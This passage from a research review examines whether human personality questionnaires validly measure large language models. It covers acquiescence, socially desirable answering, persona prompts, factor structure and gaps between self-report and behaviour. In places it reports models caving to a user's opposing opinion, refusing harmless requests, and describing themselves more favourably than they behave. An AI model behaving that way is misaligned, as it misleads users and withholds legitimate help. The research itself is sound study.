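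They also compared the correlations between GPT-3's traits with those found in people, and saw no consistent pattern. One was almost impossible because each answer came from a separate prompt, so nothing connected the seventeenth answer to one item with the seventeenth answer to another. Apart from the effects of temperature, the expected correlation was zero, and the observed ones were all between −.13 and .15. When GPT-3 could see its earlier answers, the correlations between values became large (up to .92 between achievement and power), because each answer could affect the next.

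Miotto and colleagues warn that GPT-3's training data probably included the questionnaires, and perhaps research on typical scores. They suggest using new or reworded items, but those would need validating first.

### Several inventories, no sampling

Other early studies tested more models and traits. *Personality testing of large language models* describes a study by Li and colleagues that covered both basic and dark traits. Jiang, Xu and colleagues built a Machine Personality Inventory for *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*.

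Pellert and colleagues wanted results that others could reproduce exactly, so they avoided GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whose answers vary from run to run and whose developers can change the models without notice. They used downloadable models related to BERT, which can estimate whether one text follows from another. For each questionnaire item, the researchers computed how strongly it implied each possible answer, from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". This gives the same probabilities every time, so repeated runs are unnecessary.

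Six English-language models had similar profiles on the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), with high agreeableness and extraversion and low neuroticism. Most scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, although two scored high on narcissism. The models put more weight on authority, group loyalty and purity in a questionnaire about morality than politically moderate Americans do. They also tended to disagree with statements that there are many gender identities.

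Some comparisons were more informative than the profiles. Researchers changed only the language or the pronouns in a questionnaire, so the comparisons do not depend on what a score of, say, 3.8 means for a model. One multilingual model scored as more agreeable, open and extraverted in English than in German. Another rated achievement as more important when the items used "he" than when they used "she", which suggests a gender bias.

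Most of the models rated most values as unimportant, the opposite of what GPT-3 did without memory. The two studies used different questionnaires, but neither has reverse-keyed items, so both results could reflect a tendency to choose one end of the scale. Pellert and colleagues caution that nobody had yet tested how such profiles relate to what models do in use.

### Simulated respondents

Researchers check a test's reliability and validity with correlations, which require respondents who differ. If they record a single model's most probable answers, they get only one score per trait. If they sample its answers instead, the scores vary between runs, but the differences are mostly random, as in Miotto and colleagues' study.

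Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, used persona prompts to vary a model's answers. They told the model to answer in a way that matched a short description of a person, such as someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. They combined 50 descriptions with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of wording the answer scale, and treated each of the 1,250 combinations as one respondent.

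Every respondent answered 419 items, each in a separate prompt. These included a 300-item Big Five questionnaire called the IPIP-NEO, the BFI, and scales for mood, aggression, values and creativity. The researchers recorded the most probable answer on the scale. They required the IPIP-NEO to pass four tests:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Cronbach's alpha and two related measures of at least .70 |
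| Convergent validity | An average correlation of at least .60 with the same traits on the BFI |
| Discriminant validity | Correlations between matching traits at least .40 higher, on average, than those between different traits |
| Criterion validity | Correlations with the other scales at least as strong as in people, and in the same direction |

The study's original version covered five models from Google's PaLM family. A later revision covered 18 models, adding Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. St John's College, Cambridge reports the same number of models and the same main conclusion, that scores were reliable and predictive for larger instruction-tuned models but inconsistent for smaller models and those without instruction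 tuning.

### Which models passed

The table gives the average correlations between the two Big Five questionnaires. Those for different traits ignore sign and follow from the reported differences.

| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Passed all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | .69 | .46 | No |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | .87 | .46 | Yes |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .39 | Yes |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | .87 | .39 | Yes |
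| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .44 | No |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | .82 | .53 | No |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .43 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .19 | No |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | .80 | .40 | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .56 | No |
| GPT-4o mini | .81 | .43 | No |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 | Yes |
| Six models without instruction tuning | −.01 to .05 | .02 to .29 | No |

Five of the 18 models passed, all of them instruction-tuned. Without instruction tuning, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave answers on one questionnaire that were unrelated to its answers on the other. For the untuned PaLM model, alpha ranged from −.55 to .67. Alpha becomes negative when scores on items that should rise and fall together move in opposite directions. This can happen if a model's answers depend on the wording of the response scale and not on the item, because reverse-scoring half of the answers then makes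 those scores move opposite to the rest.

The reliability requirement, an alpha of .70, is less strict than it looks because the IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait. With that many items, alpha reaches .70 when the average correlation between them is only .04. The best models did much better. Flan-PaLM 540B's alphas were .95 to .98, and .95 requires an average correlation of about .24.

Discriminant validity was the hardest test. Even in the models that passed, different traits correlated at about .4, compared with an average of .19 in the self-reports of Park and colleagues' Facebook users. Simulated people who were agreeable were probably also conscientious and calm more often than agreeable real people are.

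The researchers did not require the items to form the expected five factors. In an additional check, at least 72 per cent of the items belonged to the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45 per cent did for Mixtral, which had passed the four tests. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, are among those who have since questioned whether such questionnaires suit models at all.

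### The prompts supplied the differences

The 1,250 respondents differed only in their prompts, and some of the descriptions in those prompts nearly answer the questionnaire. One person says "I'm usually very shy", another has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out, and a third says "People notice how organized I am." To score consistently on two extraversion scales, a model has to infer from such a description how the person would answer, and do so the same way on both. This is close to the zero-shot estimation in the previous section, except that nobody knows the described person's true scores.

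The results therefore show that some models can play a person consistently, but they provide much less evidence about the model without a persona. A model could pass all four tests and still, without a persona, give erratic answers or consistent ones that are unrelated to how it usually behaves.

The sample is also smaller than it appears, because each description occurs 25 times with different wording. If the descriptions cause most of the differences, the number of independent respondents is closer to 50 than 1,250. With 50 respondents, a correlation of .40 has a margin of error of about .24, so the results don't reliably separate Mixtral, which just passed on discriminant validity, from Llama 2-Chat 70B, which missed by .01.

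The criterion test also has a weakness, because the criteria were other questionnaires that the same model answered with the same prompts. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated .74 with valuing achievement. The researchers counted it as a success when a correlation was stronger than in people, but this could also mean that the model exaggerates how closely people's traits and values are related.

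Questionnaires with highly correlated scores could still give different levels of the same trait. Median agreeableness on the BFI rose from 3.33 in the smallest Flan-PaLM model to 3.89 in the largest, but it hardly changed on the IPIP-NEO, so whether larger models seem more agreeable depends on the questionnaire.

### Setting trait levels by prompt

Serapio-García and colleagues next tried to set the traits. They collected 104 adjectives for the two ends of each trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to create nine levels. They combined each level of each trait with the 50 descriptions to create 2,250 simulated people (9 × 5 × 50), and had 12 instruction-tuned models answer the IPIP-NEO.

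In 11 of the 12 models, the requested levels and the resulting scores had an average rank correlation of at least .80. The models differed more in how far the scores moved. From the lowest requested level to the highest, the median score rose by 3.67 of a possible 4 points in Flan-PaLM 540B, but by only 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct. Traits that the prompt didn't mention stayed fairly stable, though conscientiousness and neuroticism shifted somewhat.

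Setting all five traits at once to "extremely high" or "extremely low" was harder than setting one. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness moved from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only that trait, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five. Scores for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B shifted by at least 2.5 points on average.

A model told it is extremely talkative will naturally agree that it talks a lot, so these results could reflect little more than matching synonyms. To test this, the researchers had the largest model of each family write social media posts as the same 2,250 people. They then estimated the traits expressed in the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a trait-prediction program. The average correlation between the requested trait levels and these estimates ranged from .68 to .82, depending on the model. The weakest correlation was .47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B.

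The questionnaire scores also correlated with the estimates from the posts, at .67 on average. The researchers compare this with the .38 that Park and colleagues found for people, and conclude that the questionnaire captures traits that appear in the models' behaviour. But the prompts asked for extremes that few people reach, and a wider spread of scores raises a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same. If the spread is u times as wide,

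new r = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

A correlation of .38 becomes .67 when scores are 2.2 times as spread out. The difference between models and people may therefore come largely from the prompts.

The posts are still better evidence than another questionnaire, because they show that a persona prompt changes a model's answers and its writing in the same direction. But the prompt caused both changes. To find out whether a questionnaire predicts how a model behaves without a persona, researchers would have to give the model the questionnaire and observe its behaviour, both with no trait in the prompt.

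## 2023 to 2026: testing whether the questionnaires work on models

Psychologists had validated these questionnaires for people, and most early studies assumed they would also work on models. Researchers began testing that assumption in 2023. The simplest tests change something that should not affect the scores, such as the order of the answer options, and compare the results. Other tests check for answering habits unrelated to the trait, or check whether answers to different items correlate as they do in people.

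### Reordered options and reworded items

In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023), Song, Gupta and colleagues gave about 1,000 Big Five items to several models that had not been instruction-tuned. Each item came with five lettered options, from "(A) Very Accurate" to "(E) Very Inaccurate". They then reversed the order, so that A meant "Very Inaccurate". The table shows the average scores of one model, GPT-NeoX-20B, and of people.

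| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B, original order | 3.38 | 3.06 | 3.23 | 2.89 | 3.60 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, reversed order | 2.62 | 2.90 | 2.72 | 3.08 | 2.38 |
| People | 3.44 | 3.60 | 3.41 | 3.66 | 2.80 |

The first row could pass for the profile of a fairly open and rather anxious person. But GPT-NeoX-20B had chosen "Very Accurate" for 98.89 per cent of the items. That answer earns 5 points on an item worded in the direction of the trait and 1 point on a reverse-keyed item, so

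score ≈ 1 + 4 × share of items worded in the direction of the trait

A neuroticism score of 3.60 therefore means that about 65 per cent of the neuroticism items describe a neurotic person. In the second row, every score is close to 6 minus the score above it, as expected if the model kept choosing option A. Both profiles describe the questionnaire, and neither depends on the content of the items.

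Instruction-tuned models also failed this kind of test. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave a 300-item questionnaire to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models, using prompts from three earlier studies. One prompt listed lettered options, another numbered options, and the third asked for a number from 1 to 5. The three prompts produced very different scores for the same model, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Reversing the options or the scale also changed the models' scores, although these changes have little effect on people's scores.

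Some of this may come from ChatGPT misreading the scale. The third prompt defined 1 as "agree" and 5 as "disagree", the opposite of the usual convention, and ChatGPT may have partly followed the convention instead. Its scores changed a great deal when the researchers switched the two labels, and a researcher who used only one version would not have seen that change.

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, turned 39 questionnaires into 693 yes-or-no questions. Adding a single space after a colon in the prompt took Falcon-7B from always giving a valid answer to never giving one. The researchers then changed the content of the questions for 15 models. Most gave largely the same answers when "Yes or No" became "No or Yes". A model that says yes to everything would also pass that test, but it would fail when the statement is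 negated, because a consistent respondent should then switch answers.

Ten of the 15 models switched about half the time or less, no better than chance. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored at least 60 per cent on all four consistency checks. Telling a model "You are a normal person" made it less consistent under negation. None of the non-GPT models had more than 13 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

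*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) measured the same problem on the Big Five Inventory. On average, eight models changed 62 per cent of their answers when the options came in reverse order, and 23 per cent when the items were paraphrased.

### Repeating the same test

Studies disagree about how stable models' scores are when the same questionnaire is repeated. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires repeatedly to people and models and found that the models' scores varied much more than people's. The models were also less consistent than people when the researchers reworded the items. A University of Novi Sad study in *Royal Society Open Science*, summarised in Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*, found that Llama 3 and GPT-4o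 were more consistent over time than GPT-4 and Gemini.

Two studies from 2026 found more stability. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent and fairly stable profiles, in which personality traits were steadier than scores on symptom scales. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models five times each, and each model's answers were consistent enough across runs to identify it.

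The models differ between these studies, and newer ones may answer more consistently. But agreement between identical runs is a weak test for a machine, because GPT-NeoX-20B's habit of choosing option A would also give nearly the same scores every time.

### Changing the language

Shao and colleagues gave every questionnaire in both Chinese and English. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on extraversion and lower on agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. They also tended to put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity. The size of the shift varied between models and was smallest for GPT-5.4.

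Language also affected how often the models gave valid answers. After several attempts, 17 per cent of items in English and 9 per cent in Chinese still had no valid answer, because the model refused, treated the item as inapplicable or replied in the wrong format. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 45 per cent unanswered in English and 31 per cent in Chinese, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite left only 2 per cent unanswered overall. Items about emotional stability and extraversion were among the most often unanswered, but the models answered nearly all items about dominance and harming others.

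These gaps make the language effect harder to interpret. If a model answers different items in the two languages, its scores can differ even if it answers every shared item identically. The translated items may also differ slightly in meaning, a common problem when psychologists compare people across languages.

*Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, a 2023 study, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as Americans or South Koreans, in English or Korean. GPT-4 reproduced the known differences between the two populations on all five traits, but its ratings were too high on average and varied less than people's. The study tested how well a model can imitate a nationality, whereas Shao and colleagues asked the models to answer as themselves.

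### Acquiescence

A model that answers 4 to both "I am reserved" and "I am outgoing, sociable" gets an extraversion score of 3, just like one that answers 3 to both, so a contradiction looks like a moderate personality. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two cases by using the average answers before reversal. If F is the average for items worded in the direction of the trait and R the average for reverse-keyed items, then on a scale from 1 to 5

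trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

The model that answers 4 twice and the model that answers 3 twice both have a trait score of 3, but the first has a bias of 1 and the second has none. On a scale with three items keyed towards the trait and one reverse-keyed item, answering 4 every time would give a score of (4 + 4 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 3.5, and the bias would look like extraversion.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had already found such a bias with a 50-item questionnaire in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. Their measure, agree bias, is twice Meyer and colleagues' measure and reaches 4 for a respondent who always strongly agrees. It averaged about zero among roughly a million people who took the questionnaire online. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 per cent of them, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5.

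Meyer and colleagues asked how much of the difference between models comes from bias. They gave a 300-item questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. A higher trait level raises F and lowers R, while a higher bias raises both. The correlation between F and R is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if respondents differ mainly in bias.

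| Correlation between F and R | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | .73 | .64 | .81 | .61 | .68 |
| 20,993 people | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

If trait and bias are unrelated and random error averages out over the 60 items per trait, the correlation also gives the share of the differences that comes from bias. Both F and R then have a variance equal to the trait variance T plus the bias variance B, and their covariance is B − T. So r = (B − T) / (B + T), and

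share from bias = B / (B + T) = (1 + r) / 2

For extraversion, the figure is about 90 per cent among models and 12 per cent among people. Across the five traits, Meyer and colleagues report 81 to 90 per cent for models and 9 to 16 per cent for people.

The share is relative, so it could be high because the models' biases are large or because their traits hardly differ. Most of the sampled models were downloadable ones with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models were less biased. Their bias was about as large as the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

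Sühr and colleagues suggest that models may learn to agree because people rate agreeable replies more highly during training. That can't be the whole explanation, because some of the models in Meyer and colleagues' study tended to disagree.

### Socially desirable answers

Reverse-keyed items don't reveal a tendency to choose flattering answers. A respondent with this tendency agrees with "I do a thorough job" and disagrees with "I tend to be lazy". The two answers are consistent, so the formulas above treat them as conscientiousness.

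In 2024 Aadesh Salecha and colleagues varied how many Big Five items a model saw at once, to test whether it gave more socially desirable answers when more items made the personality test easier to recognise. With more items, the models' scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait, such as higher extraversion and lower neuroticism. Reverse-keying the items reduced the shift but did not remove it, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, could not fully explain it.

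Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that instruction tuning shifted Big Five scores in the desirable direction. Developers train models to be helpful and polite, so a high agreeableness score may partly reflect a real change in behaviour rather than a distortion. But the questionnaire alone can't show whether a model behaves agreeably or only describes itself that way.

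### What measurement invariance requires

Even unbiased answers would not make a model's score comparable with a person's. Comparing the two requires measurement invariance, which psychologists usually test with the factor model

x = τ + Λξ + ε

Here x is the list of a respondent's answers and ξ is the list of their trait levels, with zero as the average. The intercepts in τ are the expected answers to each item from someone with average traits. The loadings in Λ are the amounts by which each expected answer changes when a trait rises by one unit, and ε is the remainder. In a good Big Five questionnaire, each item has a large loading on its own trait and loadings near zero on the other four.

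Invariance has several levels. The first requires the same pattern of large and small loadings in both groups. If the loadings in Λ are also equal, a one-unit difference in a trait has the same effect on the answers in both groups. Comparing average scores also requires equal intercepts in τ.

For example, suppose "I worry about things" has a loading of 0.8 for both people and models, but an intercept of 3 for people and 2 for models, because developers train models to deny having feelings. A model with an average trait level would answer 2. It would seem unusually calm by the human norm, at (2 − 3) / 0.8 = −1.25 units from the average. If the loading for models were zero, the answer would contain no information about the trait.

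### Testing the five factors

Sühr and colleagues tested the structure of the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Without personas, most of the GPT models' answers did not vary even at a temperature of 1, which left too little variation to correlate. They therefore used 100 short persona descriptions, such as one of a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. In another version, they left out the personas and fixed the first answer instead.

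When people answer, the items form five separate groups, and reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign. None of the models reproduced the five groups in any version, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between ordinary and reverse-keyed items. The researchers then measured how well the expected structure fitted the answers, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and .95 is the usual minimum. The table gives results for the version with personas and earlier answers in the prompt.

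| | Alpha | Fit: one factor for each trait | Fit: three facets for each trait | Fit: all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .94 | .49 | .61 | .32 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74 | .39 | .36 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .78 | .55 | .58 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 | .71 (another questionnaire) |

People's answers also miss the minimum, so a low value alone does not distinguish models from people. The simplest structure fits GPT-4's answers about as well as it fits people's. When the researchers add the questionnaire's three facets per trait (for extraversion, these are sociability, assertiveness and energy level), the fit improves for people but gets worse for GPT-4. With a further factor for acquiescence, people's answers reach or nearly reach the minimum, but the calculation found no solution for any model.

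The models' answers didn't fit the expected structure, so the test failed at the first level of invariance and the researchers could not compare τ and Λ between models and people. One hundred completed questionnaires is a small sample for 60 items, and small samples tend to make the fit look worse. Since the variation came from personas, the result is about how models imitate different people.

Sanne Peereboom and colleagues also compared the factor structures of people's and models' answers, using two questionnaires and three models. They concluded that the questionnaires do not measure similar traits in people and models, and that the traits may not exist in models.

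Zierahn and colleagues avoided personas by testing 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits merged almost completely, with correlations of at least .92. The original questionnaire items did not describe models adequately, but items the researchers adapted for models did. Items about parties or physical energy, which make no sense for a machine, therefore do not fully explain the missing five-factor structure.

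### Why alpha can be high when the structure is wrong

In Sühr and colleagues' table, Llama 2 has the highest alpha and the worst overall fit. This is possible because alpha uses only the correlations among items on the same scale, so it doesn't show whether those items correlate just as strongly with items for other traits.

Suppose all 60 items correlate .40 with each other after reverse-scoring, as they might if every answer depended on how desirable it sounds. Each trait has 12 items, so the variance of its total score is 12 + 132 × .40 = 64.8, and alpha is 12/11 × (1 − 12/64.8) = .89. The covariance between the totals for two different traits is 144 × .40 = 57.6, so their correlation is also 57.6/64.8 = .89. The five scores then all measure the same thing, even though each has an excellent alpha.

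Acquiescence can also raise alpha, but only on scales with few reverse-keyed items. Meyer and colleagues studied 29 personality and risk measures and found that the balance between ordinary and reverse-keyed items almost entirely predicted how reliable a measure appeared for models. They could also change a model's apparent profile by choosing different items from the same questionnaires.

### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

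Something other than the expected traits might explain how models differ. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics including personality, empathy, values and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score, the weighted sum of answers on which the models differed most, then looked for combinations of the 45 scores that captured as much of the variation as possible. The first combination accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation and the second for 12.0 per cent.

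The researchers call this first combination the "Pinocchio dimension" because it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have inner experiences. To test this interpretation, they had three psychology interns rate 300 items without knowing the hypothesis. Models that scored high on the dimension tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable items. When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less with each other on some items. A score based on those items correlated .86 with the dimension.

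Models from the same company could score very differently. GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 1.4, while Gemini-2.5-Pro scored −7.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 5.5. If two such models differ on an empathy questionnaire, the difference may therefore reflect whether they claim to have feelings rather than how they treat a distressed user.

The interpretation is incomplete, because the interns' ratings explained only 22 per cent of the variation in how strongly items related to the dimension. The scoring method may also have made the dimension look larger than it would with ordinary trait scores, since each score already captured the main difference between models on that questionnaire.

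### Results in favour of the questionnaires

In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) reached a more positive conclusion with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2, a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements. They used 15 of its scales, including depression, anxiety and anger. For each scale, they took 100 persona descriptions and added a sentence expressing the problem strongly, weakly or in reverse. In large instruction-tuned models, strong sentences raised the score in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, and reversed sentences lowered it in 95 to 97 per cent. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of a scale's internal consistency, was mostly around .80, about the same as in people.

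The researchers conclude that the questionnaire validly measures personality traits in language models. Their evidence mainly shows that models follow persona prompts, as Serapio-García and colleagues had found with other questionnaires. The strong depression prompt included "I negatively evaluate my own prospects and abilities", which nearly answers some of the items. Gupta and colleagues compare such studies to having one person take a test repeatedly while pretending to be different people. The same objection applies to Sühr and colleagues' persona experiments, but not to the studies that compared many models without personas.

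*MindShift* shows the value of questionnaires with built-in checks on how someone answers. One check detects respondents who say "true" regardless of content, and the researchers used it to exclude Falcon-7B Instruct, which had answered "true" 96 per cent of the time. Other checks flagged models that answered similar items inconsistently. The Big Five questionnaires in most of the earlier studies have no such checks.

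Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) published another favourable study, also called *AI Psychometrics*. Their 13 items asked whether respondents found Amazon's product recommendations useful and easy to use, and whether they would buy from Amazon again, so the study didn't test personality. They ran the items 500 times on each of four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and also gave them to 248 people. To make the runs differ, they started each one with a random answer to a randomly chosen question and kept all earlier answers in the prompt.

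All four models met the researchers' standards for discriminant validity, and all except Llama 2 met those for convergent validity. Usefulness and ease of use both predicted the intention to buy, as they did in people. The researchers counted this as agreement, but usefulness had the larger weight in all four models, while ease of use had the larger weight in people. The weights for usefulness and ease of use were .46 and .30 in GPT-4o, compared with .22 and .65 in people.

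This procedure doesn't use persona prompts, but it still doesn't measure a model's own attitudes. When a run starts with strong agreement, the model's later answers may be favourable because it stays consistent with the answer it was given. The results show that newer models can plausibly continue a partly completed questionnaire, which is useful for simulating survey participants.

Lee and colleagues tried to improve the test itself with TRAIT, a benchmark that replaces self-descriptions with 8,000 situations. They used GPT-4 to expand 71 items from questionnaires on the Big Five and three dark traits into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, then wrote five situations for each. In one, a person who walks to clear their mind has invited friends along, and the walks have become sociable instead of peaceful. The model chooses among four pieces of advice, two typical of someone high on the trait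 and two of someone low on it. In a sample of 200 items, two psychology professionals correctly distinguished the high-trait advice from the low-trait advice 97.5 per cent of the time.

| Average for eight models | Big Five Inventory | Yes-or-no test from Anthropic | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals when answering freely | 53.9% | 41.7% | 3.1% |
| Answers that changed with option order | 62.0% | 36.7% | 33.5% |
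| Answers that changed with a paraphrase | 22.9% | 27.1% | 24.5% |
| Answers that changed with the prompt | 37.2% | 27.2% | 31.6% |

TRAIT nearly eliminated refusals, probably because models give advice about a situation more readily than they describe themselves. Models' answers to it were no more stable under paraphrasing than their answers to the Big Five Inventory. They were much more stable under reordering, but so were answers to the yes-or-no test, which still uses self-descriptions. The number of options may therefore explain more of that improvement than the situations do.

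To check validity, Lee and colleagues mainly used persona prompts that told a model to be high or low on a trait, and counted how often its score moved accordingly. The score did so 77.5 per cent of the time for the Big Five, compared with 45.0 per cent for the Big Five Inventory. The profiles they report, however, come from models without a persona. Models with instruction tuning or similar training scored higher on agreeableness than those without it (78 versus 67 out of 100), lower on the dark traits (9 versus 27) and lower on extraversion (33 versus 47). The lower extraversion score does not fit a simple preference for desirable answers, since people usually consider extraversion desirable.

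The five situations for each description also show how much a model's choices depend on context. For agreeableness, models' answers split three to two, in either direction between high and low, for 52 per cent of the descriptions. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce such a split 62.5 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues note that people's behaviour also varies with the situation, so inconsistency across five situations does not rule out a general tendency, but finding one requires averaging over many choices, as it does with people.

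## 2024 to 2026: comparing what models say about themselves with what they do

A model can answer a questionnaire consistently and still behave in ways that its scores don't predict. Several studies have therefore compared models' scores with what the models do in other tasks. Even a valid questionnaire might correlate weakly with behaviour in those tasks, since a person's trait score correlates only about .20 with a single act.

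### Card games, stereotypes and moral dilemmas

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. Six of the models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The other six, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much larger. The researchers also took five measures of the models' behaviour, using text versions of four tasks that psychologists use with people.

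| Task | What the model does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards win points and bad ones lose them | Number of cards |
| Implicit bias | Matches words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of two social groups | How one-sided the matches are |
| Honesty | Answers factual questions, some about invented things, and rates its confidence twice | Gap between confidence and accuracy; gap between the two confidence ratings |
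| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after a user gives the opposite opinion | Whether it switches to the user's answer |

Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of the link between each trait and each behaviour. Extraverted people take more risks, for example, and people with more self-regulation stereotype less. In the models, about 24 per cent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance, so some scores were related to behaviour. However, only 52 per cent of the significant links ran in the predicted direction, about what chance would produce.

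Larger models did somewhat better. When the researchers counted all links, significant or not, 43 to 50 per cent went in the same direction as in humans for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B. Only the last figure was clearly above chance, and with 12 models there is a roughly one in four probability that at least one would pass the test by luck.

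Another weakness of the figures for individual models is that they come from 27 runs of the same model, which differed only in the system prompt (general instructions at the start of a conversation), the temperature and the random draw. If a model always described itself as agreeable and always gave in to users, its self-description would be accurate, but the two measures could not correlate because neither would vary. Han and colleagues also pooled runs from several models, which adds differences between models, and again found few consistent patterns.

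They then used persona prompts to make models more agreeable, and tested how well a run's agreeableness score predicted whether the run had used the prompt. The coefficient was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the run had used the prompt by e^3.95, or about 52. For sycophancy the coefficient was .03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The persona changed how the models described themselves but had almost no effect on whether they gave in to the user.

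This result depends partly on the wording of the prompt. Across three styles of persona prompt, the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −.05 to .32. The highest value was statistically significant and corresponds to a shift of about a third of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the change in self-description but not negligible. A persona with high self-regulation had no significant effect on risk-taking with any of the three styles.

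The choice of behaviour may matter too. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of three models in which agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation. Agreeableness has more to do with cooperating than with changing one's answer to a moral dilemma.

### A questionnaire written for models

The links may be weak because the Big Five describe how people differ, while models may differ mainly in habits that no human questionnaire covers, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 240 new statements and 60 new scenarios that each offer four possible responses. The items describe visible habits and avoid words for feelings. One statement reads "I provide more context and background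 than the user explicitly asked for".

Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Factor analysis of the statements gave five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that fitted them best:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with them)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement)
- guardedness (caution and refusing ambiguous requests)
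- boldness (originality, confidence and strong opinions)
- verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help)

The scales had alphas of at least .93, and the same five factors appeared in both halves of the runs.

To observe behaviour, Contreras gave every model 20 everyday requests five times each, producing 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the five factors, giving 906 ratings in all. Three language models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also served as judges, and each rated all the replies except those by its own developer's models. The table shows how the average scores of the 25 models correlated.

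| Factor | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and model judges | People's ratings and model judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people's ratings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
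| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

The models' self-reports correlated .09 on average with people's ratings of them, with a margin of error from −.07 to .18. In the Norwegian study, people's self-reports correlated more strongly with their colleagues' ratings, at .53 for extraversion and .38 for agreeableness. The people who rated the models had seen far less of them than colleagues see of each other, but their ratings correlated .51 with those of the model judges, so they were not just noise.

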